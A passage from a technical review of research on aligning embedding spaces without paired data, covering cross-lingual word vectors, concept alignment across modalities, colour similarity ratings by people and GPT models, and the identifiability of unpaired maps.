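Rich word forms can't be the whole explanation, because Hungarian also has more than ten cases and still reached 45%. Søgaard and colleagues suspect that the results depend on whether a language marks grammatical relations mainly on the dependent word (as in "the king's house", where "king" carries the mark) or also on the main word. They acknowledge that French doesn't fit this pattern, and a dozen languages are too few to settle it. The Estonian–Finnish result is more informative because each language fails when paired with English but works when paired with the other. The failures therefore come from differences between the two spaces, not from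 either space alone.

The zeros also hide some luck. In about one run in ten, Estonian, Finnish and Greek did as well as Turkish.

The Finnish Wikipedia corpus in this experiment had only 12 million words, compared with 363 million for Spanish. Søgaard and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a Finnish web corpus of 1.7 billion words, still got 0.0, and concluded that corpus size does not explain the failure. However, the English vectors presumably still came from Wikipedia. If so, the test replaced a small corpus with one on different subjects, and a difference in subjects turned out to be just as damaging.

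They showed this with three kinds of text: proceedings of the European Parliament, Wikipedia and documents about medicines, each cut to 1.1 million sentences. English–Spanish translation worked whenever both sides came from the same kind of text, and its accuracy was close to zero whenever they did not. Cutting Wikipedia to this size also lowered Spanish accuracy from 81% to 47%. Finnish and Hungarian did badly in every combination at this size.

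The third change was the training algorithm. The fastText software has two algorithms. Skip-gram learns to predict a word's neighbours from the word, and cbow learns to predict the word from its neighbours. With skip-gram vectors for English and cbow vectors for Spanish, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 0.0%. The Spanish cbow vectors agreed with human judgements of word similarity about as well as the skip-gram ones, so the drop was not due to poor vectors. Smaller differences, such as a context window of ten words for one language and two for the other, lowered accuracy by less than two points.

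This result is the most worrying one for anyone who wants to translate between arbitrary encoders, because translation failed between two good sets of vectors for an easy language pair when they were trained differently. But the failure may be due more to the adversarial method than to the spaces. Grave and colleagues used a better starting point and aligned two English embeddings from different algorithms almost perfectly.

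Søgaard and colleagues found similar evidence when they reduced the vectors from 300 numbers to 40. Translation accuracy for Spanish fell to 50%, but Estonian rose from zero to 14%, Finnish to 15% and Greek to 24%. They suggest that the longer vectors overfit to peculiarities of each language. If so, the languages share a broad layout that language-specific detail in the longer vectors had obscured.

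### Measuring how far two spaces differ

Søgaard and colleagues compared spaces directly by turning each into a graph that links every word to its nearest neighbours. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the words in one turns it into the other. The graphs for the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations were not isomorphic. The graphs for frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations were isomorphic in one of ten random samples.

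This is a very strict test, because a single missing link is enough to fail it, and English–Spanish fails it nine times out of ten while translating very well. They therefore introduced a graded measure. Let A be the table with a 1 for every pair of linked words and 0 elsewhere, and let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each word's number of links. The matrix L = D − A is the graph's Laplacian, and its eigenvalues depend on the shape of the graph but not on the names or order of the words. The measure compares the largest eigenvalues of the two graphs:

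Δ = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (λ₁ᵢ − λ₂ᵢ)²

Here k is the number of eigenvalues needed to cover 90% of their total, taken from whichever graph needs fewer. Suppose three words are all linked to one another in English, but one of the three links is missing in Finnish. The eigenvalues are 3, 3 and 0 for English and 3, 1 and 0 for Finnish. Both graphs need two eigenvalues, so k = 2 and Δ = (3 − 3)² + (3 − 1)² = 4. A Δ of 0 would not prove that the graphs are the same, since different graphs can have identical eigenvalues.

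Across the eight language pairs in the table, the accuracy of the adversarial method fell as Δ rose, with a correlation of −0.89. That is a strong correlation, but there are only eight points, and much of it comes from the gap between the three pairs that failed (all with Δ above 5) and the five that worked (all below 4). Δ is also limited in practice because Søgaard and colleagues computed it from groups of ten words and their known translations. Like CKA, it therefore needs the paired examples that unpaired translation is supposed to do without.

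### A small dictionary from identical spelling

Two languages usually share some written words, such as names, numerals and loanwords. Søgaard and colleagues used all the words spelled identically in both vocabularies as a starting dictionary for the refinement step of Conneau and colleagues. Some of these pairs are wrong ("Gift" is German for "poison"), but a rotation fitted to many pairs can still be accurate if a few are bad. Accuracy rose from zero to 31% for Estonian and 28% for Finnish. It reached 43% even for Greek, which has a different alphabet, presumably because Greek texts contain names and technical terms in Latin letters.

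So a rotation that translates nearly a third of the Estonian words exists, and refinement can find it from a rough start. The adversarial method failed because it did not find such a start. A score of zero can therefore mean either that no rotation fits well or that a search without pairs did not reach one that does.

In *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019) tested the more robust method of Artetxe and colleagues, which starts from sorted similarity profiles. They used 15 languages, none of them English, in all 210 combinations of source and target. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct translation in the ranked list, so a method that always ranks the correct translation second scores 0.5. In 87 of the 210 combinations, the score was 0.01 or less in all five runs. Translation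 from Korean and Thai failed into every other language.

They then gave the same method a starting dictionary of 500 or 1,000 word pairs in place of the one it guesses. It never failed, and it beat the unsupervised version in all 210 combinations. These are some of the pairs on which the unsupervised version got nowhere:

| Language pair | No dictionary | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
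| Georgian–Finnish | 0.004 | 0.285 | 0.306 |
| Norwegian–Basque | 0.000 | 0.266 | 0.300 |
| Finnish–Korean | 0.000 | 0.192 | 0.211 |
| Turkish–Thai | 0.000 | 0.109 | 0.137 |

A tiny dictionary beats none only when the program goes on to extend it. Without this self-learning, a plain rotation fitted to 1,000 pairs averaged 0.071 over all combinations, about half the unsupervised average of 0.140. According to Vulić and colleagues, earlier papers found unsupervised methods as good as supervised ones because they compared a carefully tuned unsupervised pipeline with a supervised fit without self-learning. When both methods were treated equally, using a dictionary also gave better results for closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan.

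This is a strong reason to use pairs for word translation, since a few hundred are available for most written languages. The argument is weaker where pairs can't be obtained. Scores for distant languages also stayed low even with a dictionary, so the first question, how well any rotation can fit, remained open.

### Rare words and small corpora

An embedding summarises the contexts in which a word occurs, so a rare word's embedding is based on little data. Søgaard and colleagues kept every word with at least six occurrences and used a window of two words on each side, which leaves the rarest words with 24 context words. Suppose "vet" makes up 1% of the context words of some word in the language at large. A sample of 24 context words has a 79% chance of not containing "vet", while a sample of 24,000 would contain it about 240 times, give or take 15. The sampling errors in two languages are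 unrelated, so they move a word and its translation to different positions relative to other words, and no rotation can undo that. FastText reduces the problem by building vectors partly from letter sequences, so a rare word's vector also uses information from words with similar spelling.

Nearly every word is rare in a small corpus, and languages unlike English also tend to have less text online. The failures on languages such as Estonian could therefore come from a lack of text rather than from linguistic difference. *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020), by the same three researchers as the 2018 paper, argued that most of the variation in accuracy between language pairs comes from the amount of text and the length of training, and that linguistic difference explains only part of it.

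Their cleanest experiment used only English, so any failure must come from the training. They aligned vectors trained on part of Wikipedia with vectors trained on all of it, and checked whether each word was matched to itself. Frequent words reached a perfect score only when the smaller corpus had a million sentences, and infrequent words needed five million. Most small Wikipedias have less text than that. The Armenian and Latvian Wikipedias are about as large as a million Spanish sentences.

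They found a similar difference between frequency bands when they aligned English with Spanish, using 300 test pairs from each band:

| English words, by frequency rank | Spanish sentences needed before accuracy levels off |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | 1 to 2 million |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | about 10 million |
| 20,000 to 50,000 | about 10 million |

Training for longer also helped. The similarity between the spaces kept rising even after translation scores and training error had levelled off. Vulić and colleagues speculate that random fluctuations during continued training push the vectors into more typical arrangements, which are more likely to match across languages.

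To separate the effects of the text from those of the language, they shrank the Spanish Wikipedia to match the size and topics of a smaller Wikipedia, and finally reduced all words to their dictionary forms to remove most of the differences in endings. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks for alignment with English using a known dictionary.

| Training text | Spanish | Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
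| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Spanish cut to the same size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Same size and similar topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| The same, with dictionary forms only | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

They present the fall in the gap from 0.291 to 0.129 as evidence that training conditions account for much of the gap. The individual rows support a weaker conclusion. Matching size and topics removed only 0.048 of the gap. Most of the reduction came in the last step, where Spanish got much worse and Basque did not improve. Basque is unrelated to any other known language, and it remained clearly harder to align even with comparable text.

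Galician, a close relative of Spanish, caught up completely once the corpora were the same size. Quechua did too, but only because both languages scored near zero with 409,000 words of text, where almost any two languages would tie. The gap between Bengali and Tamil narrowed only from 0.152 to 0.121. Too little text is therefore enough to ruin an alignment, which makes the 2018 comparisons between large and small languages hard to interpret. But the distance between languages still matters when the amount of text is equal, and for Basque and Tamil it seems to matter more than the paper's summary suggests.

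If training is partly responsible, changing the training may be better than improving the map. *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* recommends this, and *IsoVec* (2022) is a later example that tries to control the similarity of two word embedding spaces during training.

### Texts about different things

Good vectors trained on plenty of text can still fail to match if the texts cover different subjects. "Resolution" appears near "assembly" and "adopted" in United Nations documents, but near "screen" and "pixels" on the web. In *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020) measured how this affects a full translation system. They took the system that Artetxe and colleagues build on top of a word map, varied only the training text, and scored the translations of news articles with BLEU.

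| Training text | French to English | Russian to English |
|---|---|---|
| Matched sentence pairs (supervised) | 29.9 | 26.9 |
| The same UN documents in both languages, pairing hidden | 27.6 | 23.7 |
| Different UN documents in each language | 27.0 | 21.2 |
| UN documents in the source language, web pages in English | 3.9 | 0.7 |

Unpaired translation worked well in the first three rows, at least for French, where the score fell only three points when the system had no translated sentences to learn from. Scores collapsed in the last row because the system combined two kinds of text, UN documents and web pages. Web text was usable on its own, as a system trained on web pages in both languages scored 22.4 for French and 13.8 for Russian. The two halves of the UN corpus shared 54% of their English vocabulary, while the UN documents and web pages shared 26%.

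Chance played a large part in the French result. When Marchisio and colleagues repeated the early steps ten times, the dictionary was right for fewer than 0.1% of words in five runs and for more than 15% in the other five. One complete rerun that got a good dictionary reached a BLEU score of 17.4 instead of 3.9. Repeating only the mapping step on the same vectors changed little, so the difference came from randomness in training the vectors. Evidently, one set of vectors can give self-learning a starting point it can improve while another set, trained on the same text with the same settings, does not. The Russian system with mismatched texts, by contrast, failed every time.

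The system did no better on the languages that unsupervised translation is meant to help. It scored 0.4 translating from Nepali and 0.2 from Sinhala, both of which have little good-quality text and are distant from English.

### Words that people use differently

People may use a word and its dictionary translation for different things, so some mismatches are not training errors. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, measured this for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, using fastText vectors and known translations. For each word, they took its 100 nearest neighbours and looked up their translations. They then correlated the word's similarities to its neighbours with its translation's similarities to the translated neighbours. "Beautiful" has a cosine similarity of 0.55 with "colourful" and 0.53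 with "love", while French "beau" has 0.22 and 0.32 with their translations, so the pair aligns poorly.

Two sets of English vectors from different corpora had an average alignment of only 0.53, which is a rough guide to the highest score to expect. Number words, words for time and common kinship terms aligned best, scoring between 0.49 and 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28, "move" 0.14 and "feather" 0.12. The researchers attribute the high scores to those words belonging to tightly organised systems. "Five" relates to "ten" almost exactly as "cinco" relates to "diez", whereas the position of "feather" is less constrained by its relations to other words.

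The evidence is mixed on whether concrete words align better than abstract ones, as one would expect given that people everywhere encounter many of the same objects. Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between alignment and concreteness. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete meanings varied less than abstract ones in 35 languages. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that a mapping will do well on words for physical objects and badly on words for ideas.

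Word class is a better guide. Verbs, conjunctions and prepositions aligned worst in Thompson's study. Verbs also did worst in the 2018 experiments, scoring 66% for English–Spanish, compared with 81% for nouns and 86% for adjectives.

Meanings also aligned better between languages whose speakers had more customs in common, even after accounting for geography and the history of the languages. The link was strongest for words about food and drink. All these words can be translated in principle, but a culture-bound word such as "fjord" or "sabbath" may have no counterpart in the other vocabulary, and a nearest-neighbour search will still return some word.

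### Translating through sentences

These findings come from a period, roughly 2018 to 2020, when the standard tool was one fixed vector per word. Multilingual models soon offered a way around many of the failures. Shi, Zettlemoyer and Wang (2021), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction via Unsupervised Bitext Construction and Word Alignment*, used such a model to search two Wikipedias for sentences that appear to be translations of each other. The model then matched individual words within each sentence pair by comparing their vectors in context, and a simple count turned the matches into a dictionary:

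score(s, t) = matches(s, t) / (co-occurrences(s, t) + 20)

A pair that appears together once and matches once gets 1/21, about 0.05, while a pair that matches in 80 of 100 appearances gets 80/120, about 0.67. Adding 20 to the denominator keeps pairs that matched once by chance out of the dictionary.

Averaged over 12 language pairs, this method reached an F1 score (which penalises both wrong and missing translations) of 64.8, compared with 36.2 for the unsupervised mapping method of Artetxe and colleagues. From English to Chinese, the scores were 51.7 and 12.8. The advantage over mapping was larger for rare words. A few well-matched sentences can be enough to translate a rare word, even though its fixed vector is mostly noise. However, Shi and colleagues found that their own methods did better on infrequent source words than on frequent ones, perhaps because common words have more senses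 that can be confused.

They also inspected 20 Chinese–English answers that the test had marked wrong for each method, this time giving both methods a starting dictionary. Of the 20 from their own method, 18 were acceptable translations missing from the reference list, compared with 11 of the 20 from the mapping method. The mapping method's real errors included wrong words from the right region of the embedding space, such as "Shanghai" for Tianjin, "peony" for lily and "intangible" for tangible.

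## Matching colours and everyday concepts by structure alone

When vocabularies contain tens of thousands of words, it is hard to see why a matching came out wrong. With three concepts, we can check every possible matching by hand, though the one that fits best may still be wrong.

### When the wrong matching fits better

Suppose two agents each have their own distances between concepts A, B and C, with B and C almost equally far from A.

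| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| A–C | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| B–C | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If we count each pair once and add up the squared differences, as in Gromov-Wasserstein matching, the true matching has an error of (1.00 − 1.05)² + (1.05 − 1.00)² = 0.005. Matching the first agent's B to the second agent's C, and C to B, compares 1.00 with 1.00, 1.05 with 1.05 and 0.80 with 0.80, so the error is 0. A better algorithm would not fix this, because the wrong matching has the lowest possible error.

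The size of the disagreement matters less than one might expect. Subtracting the cost of the swapped matching from the cost of the true one gives

−2 (AB₁ − AC₁)(AB₂ − AC₂)

where AB₁ is the first agent's distance from A to B, and so on. The true matching is cheaper whenever both agents have the same concept nearer to A. If B and C were really at distances 1.00 and 1.50, errors of 0.05 could not reverse their order. If they are equally far from A for either agent, the expression is zero and the two matchings tie. This is the exact symmetry of the earlier toy case, where "dog" lay halfway between "cat" and "car".

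A fourth concept can break the tie. Let D be close to B and far from C, with the same sort of error as before. The first agent's distances from D to A, B and C are 0.90, 0.40 and 1.10, and the second agent's are 0.90, 0.45 and 1.05. The total mismatch for the true matching is now 0.010, twice as much as before, but swapping B and C gives 0.845. The true matching also has the lowest mismatch of all 24 possible matchings.

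A known pair can also rule out the swap, but only if it includes a concept that the swap moves. Knowing that B corresponds to B is enough, but knowing that A corresponds to A doesn't help, because the swap leaves A where it is.

### How many everyday concepts it takes

Real concepts have many neighbours, so larger sets should be easier to match. Roads and Love (2019) measured the size of this effect in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*. They asked whether a child could in principle learn the names of things without anyone pointing at them, by noticing that words and objects have the same pattern of relations.

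The text embeddings came from 840 billion tokens of web text, the image embeddings from about 9 million pictures labelled with the objects in them, and the audio embeddings from about 2 million ten-second YouTube clips labelled with their sounds. For each source, the GloVe algorithm placed concepts according to how often they occurred together.

Roads and Love scored a mapping between two systems by listing the similarities between all pairs of concepts in each system and computing the rank correlation between the two lists. They then drew up to 10,000 random mappings for every possible number of errors and checked whether more accurate mappings had higher scores. For text and images, the answer depended heavily on the number of concepts:

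| Number of concepts | Correlation between a mapping's score and its accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

With ten concepts the score is almost useless as a guide, and with a hundred it is very good, but even then the highest-scoring mapping may be wrong. Roads and Love call a wrong mapping misleading if it scores higher than the true one. Their "alignment strength" is 1 when no wrong mappings are misleading and 0 when all of them are. For text and images, with 59 concepts, it was 0.945. If the measure is one minus the share of misleading mappings, about one in twenty of the sampled wrong mappings scored higher than the true one.

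Most of these are probably near misses. When Roads and Love swapped two concepts of the same kind, such as pear and apple, the score fell by 0.16% on average. When they swapped concepts of different kinds, such as pear and violin, it fell by 1.31%.

Adding a third source also helped, mostly for small sets. With ten concepts, alignment strength rose from 0.50 for text and images to 0.61 when the mapping also had to fit the audio embeddings. With 59 concepts, it rose from 0.945 to 0.954. Extra sources presumably help because a coincidence that makes a wrong mapping look good in one pair of systems is unlikely to recur in the others. In a related test, adding noise to an image embedding lowered alignment strength from about 0.99 to 0.85, and using several noisy versions together raised it to about 0.95.

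The choice of concepts matters as well as their number. The words that children learn earliest were easier to align than random words. In the smallest sets, alignment strength was 0.65 for the early words and 0.53 for the random ones. Roads and Love note that systems are hard to align when each concept is equally similar to all the others, since nothing then distinguishes one concept from another. They suggest that children may learn some words early because those words form a distinctive pattern.

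These results have two limits. First, Roads and Love evaluated random mappings constructed from the correct answer and left the search for the best mapping to future work. Second, the image embeddings came from labels that people or machines had attached to the pictures, so the images had been divided into human categories in advance. When Roads and Love repeated the analysis with embeddings computed from pixels by a network trained without labels, alignment strength was still relatively high.

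### Colours, people and language models

Colours are a useful test because people can rate how different two of them look without naming them. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) used ratings of 93 colours by 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. Participants rated pairs of colours from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different), and the researchers averaged the ratings within each group.

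They then asked two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate every pair on the same scale. The prompt identified each colour only by its hex code, a six-character code for its amounts of red, green and blue. The researchers also computed the differences with two standard colour models, RGB and LAB, to check whether a simple formula could do as well.

Each comparison used only the two tables of differences. Kawakita and colleagues ran the Gromov-Wasserstein search 500 times, each time with a random start and a different setting for how soft the matching could be. They chose the run with the smallest mismatch between the two tables before looking at the labels. The table compares each set of ratings with those of people with typical colour vision. The middle column is a rank correlation computed with the colours correctly paired.

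| Source of the ratings | Correlation | Colours matched correctly without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour model | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour model | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random guessing would match one colour in 93, or 1.1%. GPT-4 matched 85 of them and LAB matched 4, although their correlations with the human ratings were only 0.06 apart. A correlation can be high because both tables separate reds from blues, but that does little to distinguish one red from another. GPT-3.5's mistakes mostly paired similar colours, while LAB's did not. A matching that had rotated or flipped the whole colour space would produce mistakes like LAB's.

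The GPT-4 result is impressive, but it concerns the model's ratings, not its embeddings, which Kawakita and colleagues could not examine. They also note that the participants came from an English-speaking region and that the models were presumably trained mostly on English text, so a shared culture may have contributed to the match. A version of GPT-4 given the colours as patches did slightly less well than the version given colour codes.

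Other kinds of perception may not align in such detail. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* used the same method to match people's visual judgements of materials with their verbal descriptions. The two agreed on broad categories but not on individual items.

### The inverted spectrum

Symmetry is also central to the inverted spectrum, an old thought experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* attributes to Locke. One person sees ripe tomatoes the way another sees grass, and sees grass the way the other sees ripe tomatoes, but both call tomatoes red. Ross's handbook chapter *spectrum inversion* describes the idea more exactly as a flip of one or both axes of psychological colour space, which represents how colours relate in hue, saturation and lightness.

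Philosophers use the case of an inverted spectrum to argue that facts about experience go beyond facts about function or behaviour. As PhilPapers' *the inverted spectrum* explains, the argument relies on colour having an axis of symmetry, so that a flip preserves all the relations between colour sensations. It isn't obvious that colour has such an axis. The course notes *spectrum inversion* (2009) list asymmetries as the main problem, such as purple appearing to be a distinct hue. A flip that moved purple to a position where colours do not look distinct in this way would change the relations.

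Unpaired matching can detect some inversions but not others. If colour space is asymmetrical, a person with inverted experiences would rate the similarity of two reds as other people rate that of the corresponding greens, so the matching would pair that person's reds with other people's greens. If colour space were perfectly symmetrical, the inverted person would give the same ratings as everyone else, so the matching would pair red with red and would not detect the inversion.

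In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, the earlier study that collected the human ratings, similarity ratings alone were enough to align people with typical colour vision correctly with one another, but not to align colour-blind people with them. An earlier preprint with the same title also reported successful alignment across participants for judgements of 1,854 natural objects. The colour results are evidence against a detectable inversion shared by a large part of the population. Because the study compared groups, it could miss an inversion in a few people, and the researchers acknowledged in a University of Tokyo press release that they could not say anything about individual differences.

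Press coverage described the work as the strongest evidence yet that people share the same experiences of colour. IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* disputes this. The objection is sound insofar as a perfectly symmetrical inversion of colour experience would change no ratings, so no set of ratings could rule it out.

### Which maps unpaired data can identify

The same difficulty arises when a program learns a map between two continuous clouds of points. The counterpart of a colour flip is a measure-preserving automorphism, a transformation that moves individual points but leaves their overall distribution unchanged. For example, if numbers are drawn from a bell curve centred on 10, the function h(x) = 20 − x turns 13 into 7 and 7 into 13, but the results follow the same bell curve. If g is the correct map into a second space, applying h and then g produces exactly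 the right cloud there but matches every number except 10 with the wrong partner.

Distributions less symmetrical than a bell curve can also be transformed in ways that move individual points but leave the distribution unchanged. Shrestha and Fu (2024) proved in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* that such a transformation exists for any continuous distribution whose density is positive throughout a region without holes. A method that only matches two such distributions, and puts no limits on the map between them, therefore never has a unique answer.

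Learning maps in both directions does not rule out the flipped map. CycleGAN, a method for translating between kinds of images, penalises a pair of maps if an image translated there and back differs from the original. The flipped map passes this test because it is just as reversible as the correct one. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (2020) shows that the exact solutions correspond one to one with the symmetries of the data.

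Shrestha and Fu tested this by translating handwritten digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees. They measured how closely the outputs as a group resembled real rotated digits, and how far each output was from the digit it should have become. Lower is better on both measures. Plain CycleGAN and their own method scored nearly the same on the first, at 16.11 and 16.07, but on the second CycleGAN scored 0.34 and their method 0.11. CycleGAN produced convincing digits, but often the wrong ones, and comparing overall distributions could not reveal this error.

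The word-translation methods avoid most of this trouble by allowing only orthogonal maps, so only symmetries that are rotations or reflections can still cause errors. A perfectly round bell-shaped cloud looks the same after any rotation, so its orientation cannot be determined from unpaired data. If the spread differs along every axis, most rotations no longer fit, but the cloud still looks the same when flipped along any axis. In 768 dimensions this leaves 2⁷⁶⁸ combinations of flips that fit equally well. The methods therefore rely on irregularities such as dense clusters, gaps and lopsided tails, which subject matter provides in real embeddings.

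When the shape of the cloud isn't enough, group labels can help, even without paired examples. Shrestha and Fu's method requires the translated zeros to match the genuine rotated zeros, the ones to match the ones, and so on, without knowing which zero corresponds to which. For example, the data might have a second group centred on 14 alongside the earlier bell curve centred on 10. The flip that preserves the first group is 20 − x and the flip that preserves the second is 28 − x, so no single flip preserves both.

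The exact condition is that, for any two separate regions, at least one group has a different share of its members in each. If a pair of groups fails this condition with probability at most ρ, then I groups recover the true map with probability at least

1 − ρ^(I(I − 1)/2)

With ρ = 0.5, the guarantee is only 50% for two groups but rises to 98% for four, because four groups contain six pairs. The proof assumes that every item has exactly one counterpart, which Shrestha and Fu acknowledge is often untrue, as when one drawing corresponds to many photographs.

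The other remedy is to use known pairs, and in theory one may be enough. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) assume that each feature of the source affects only some features of the target, in a pattern that lets one isolate the influence of each. They look for the map that matches the two distributions with the fewest such influences. This map can be wrong only by reordering the features or flipping some of them, and there are finitely many ways to do this. Each wrong map agrees with the true one only on a set of points that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. A single random pair therefore rules them all out, as knowing the partner of B did in the three-concept example. With noise and imperfect models, they find that up to ten pairs are usually enough for images of 128 by 128 pixels.

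The theorem does not transfer directly to unrelated encoders, because a rotation between two arbitrary coordinate systems usually makes every output coordinate depend on every input coordinate. This violates the theorem's assumption about influences. But similar reasoning applies to the bell-shaped cloud with 2⁷⁶⁸ possible flips. One exact pair would settle the direction of all 768 axes, provided none of its coordinates along them is zero. In practice, noise could reverse the signs of the smaller coordinates, so settling every direction would take more pairs. For the perfectly round cloud, one pair fixes only a single direction and leaves the others free.

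### How often the search ends in the wrong place

A program can check all six matchings of three concepts, but 300 concepts have about 10⁶¹⁴ possible matchings, too many to check. Practical algorithms instead improve a starting guess step by step and stop when no small change helps. They may stop at a local optimum far from the best matching.

Measuring how often this happens requires knowing the best matching. Ryner, Kronqvist and Karlsson (2023), in *Globally solving the Gromov-Wasserstein problem for point clouds*, developed an algorithm guaranteed to find it for points in two or three dimensions. They ran an ordinary local search from random starting points until it found an equally good matching, giving up after 1,000 starts. The table shows the average number of starts it needed on nearly symmetrical two-dimensional problems, with five runs of each.

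| Points in each set | Evenly spread over a disc | Drawn from a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64 | 10 |
| 200 | 129 | 61 |
| 300 | 366 | 75 |
| 400 | 321 (2 of 5 runs gave up) | 142 (1 of 5 runs gave up) |

Even in the easiest case, roughly nine in ten searches failed to find the best matching, and for 300 points on a disc more than 99 in 100 failed. A disc of evenly spread points looks almost the same after any rotation, so a search can get stuck in many rotated matchings. Less symmetrical data should be easier. However, Ryner and colleagues knew when to stop searching only because they already knew the lowest possible value of the objective. Someone with real data can search from many starting points and keep the best result, as Kawakita and colleagues did with 500, but cannot tell whether a better matching exists.

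The guaranteed algorithm is not yet a solution for embeddings. The space it searches has one more dimension than the product of the dimensions of the two point sets, which gives 5 for two-dimensional shapes, 10 for three-dimensional ones and 90,001 for two sets of 300-dimensional word vectors. It matched 2,000 points in two dimensions in about eight minutes, but took more than an hour to match 400 two-dimensional points to three-dimensional ones.

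Wrong local optima can also distort conclusions drawn from the matching cost. Ryner and colleagues compared images of adeno-associated virus particles, which are nearly round and look similar from several angles. The local search often returned a rotated matching and overestimated how much two particles differed. Grouping the particles by the exact costs instead agreed better with an expert's classification.

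Running the search from more starting points helps only if the true matching has the lowest cost. It can't correct the three-concept swap, which even a complete search returns. Correcting that error takes another concept or a known pair. In *Covariance alignment*, Han, Rigollet and Stepaniants (2023) studied a statistical model of matching the features of two datasets without knowing which correspond. They proved that the Gromov-Wasserstein method is minimax optimal in that model, meaning that no other method has a substantially better worst-case error.

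## Describing items by their similarity to shared reference points

A single known pair can rule out a wrong matching that structure alone would allow, and a few hundred make the search for a matching unnecessary. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, choose a list of items that both encoders have embedded, called anchors, and replace every vector with its cosine similarities to the anchors:

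r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₘ))

This list is the item's relative representation. Artetxe and colleagues had no known pairs, so they had to sort their lists of similarities. With anchors, a program can compare the lists entry by entry. But every anchor is a known pair, so the method is not unpaired translation.

### Why the lists match

In the four-word toy case, cat, dog and car are the anchors for describing kitten. The table gives kitten's cosine similarity to each anchor. Encoders A and B differ by a quarter turn. The last two columns show the similarities if encoder B triples the length of every vector, or adds (1, 0) to every vector.

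| Anchor | Encoder A | Encoder B | B, vectors tripled | B, vectors shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| dog | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| car | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.28 | 0.60 |

The first three columns agree because an orthogonal map preserves angles, and rescaling multiplies the top and bottom of the cosine formula by the same factor, which cancels. A shift changes the angles, so kitten and car now look similar. Moschella and colleagues accept this weakness because networks commonly include normalisation steps that centre their vectors.

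The list has one entry per anchor, however many numbers the encoder produces. Encoders with 384 and 768 coordinates therefore become directly comparable.

### Two sets of English word vectors

Moschella and colleagues first compared FastText and Word2Vec vectors trained on different English texts. They took about 20,000 words shared by both sets and drew 300 anchors at random. With the original vectors, the mean reciprocal rank of the correct word was 0.00. With the lists of similarities to the anchors, it was 0.94 from FastText to Word2Vec and 0.98 in the other direction, so the closest list nearly always belonged to the same word.

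The two spaces agreed less about neighbours. The researchers took each word's ten nearest neighbours in each space and divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both sets. The average was 0.34 in one direction and 0.39 in the other. A typical word therefore kept about half of its neighbours, since sharing five out of ten gives 5/15, or 0.33. The paper instead interprets 0.34 as an exact match 34% of the time.

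Matching was less accurate for images. With 500 anchors, two encoders of photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten kinds of object, reached a mean reciprocal rank of only about 0.3, although their lists for the same photograph had an average cosine similarity of 0.97. The score was presumably low because many photographs of the same kind of object have almost the same list.

### Connecting encoders and decoders trained apart

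The lists also let one network use another's embeddings. A decoder is the part of a network that turns an embedding into an output, such as a label or a reconstructed image. Moschella and colleagues trained a decoder on the lists from one encoder, then used it on lists from another encoder without further training. Earlier methods for joining networks trained a small connecting map for each join.

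The first experiments used autoencoders, which compress an image into an embedding and then reconstruct it. Each network was trained five times with different random seeds. Averaged over four image datasets, a decoder using the original vectors had an error of 1.6 with its own encoder and 100.6 with an encoder from another run. With lists of similarities to 500 anchors, the error rose to 2.8 within the same run but fell to 8.2 across runs. The paper describes the improvement across runs as up to two orders of magnitude, but its figures for individual datasets give factors of 5 to 35.

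For text, they combined classifiers with four pretrained language encoders. These are the average F1 scores in percent:

| Task | Same encoder, lists | Different encoder, original vectors | Different encoder, lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 88.1 | 21.5 | 75.9 |
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry | 97.4 | 7.0 | 80.5 |
| Positive or negative review | 85.1 | 49.6 | 72.4 |
| Star rating of a review | 48.9 | 19.0 | 33.2 |

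The encyclopedia score varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 21 points, so some combinations worked much worse than the average suggests.

They then applied a classifier trained on English reviews to reviews in other languages, using a separate encoder for each language. The anchors were either English reviews and their machine translations or 768 Wikipedia sentences available in all four languages. The classifier had to tell positive reviews from negative ones, a task on which guessing scores about 50.

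| Language of the reviews | Original vectors | Anchors from translated reviews | Anchors from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

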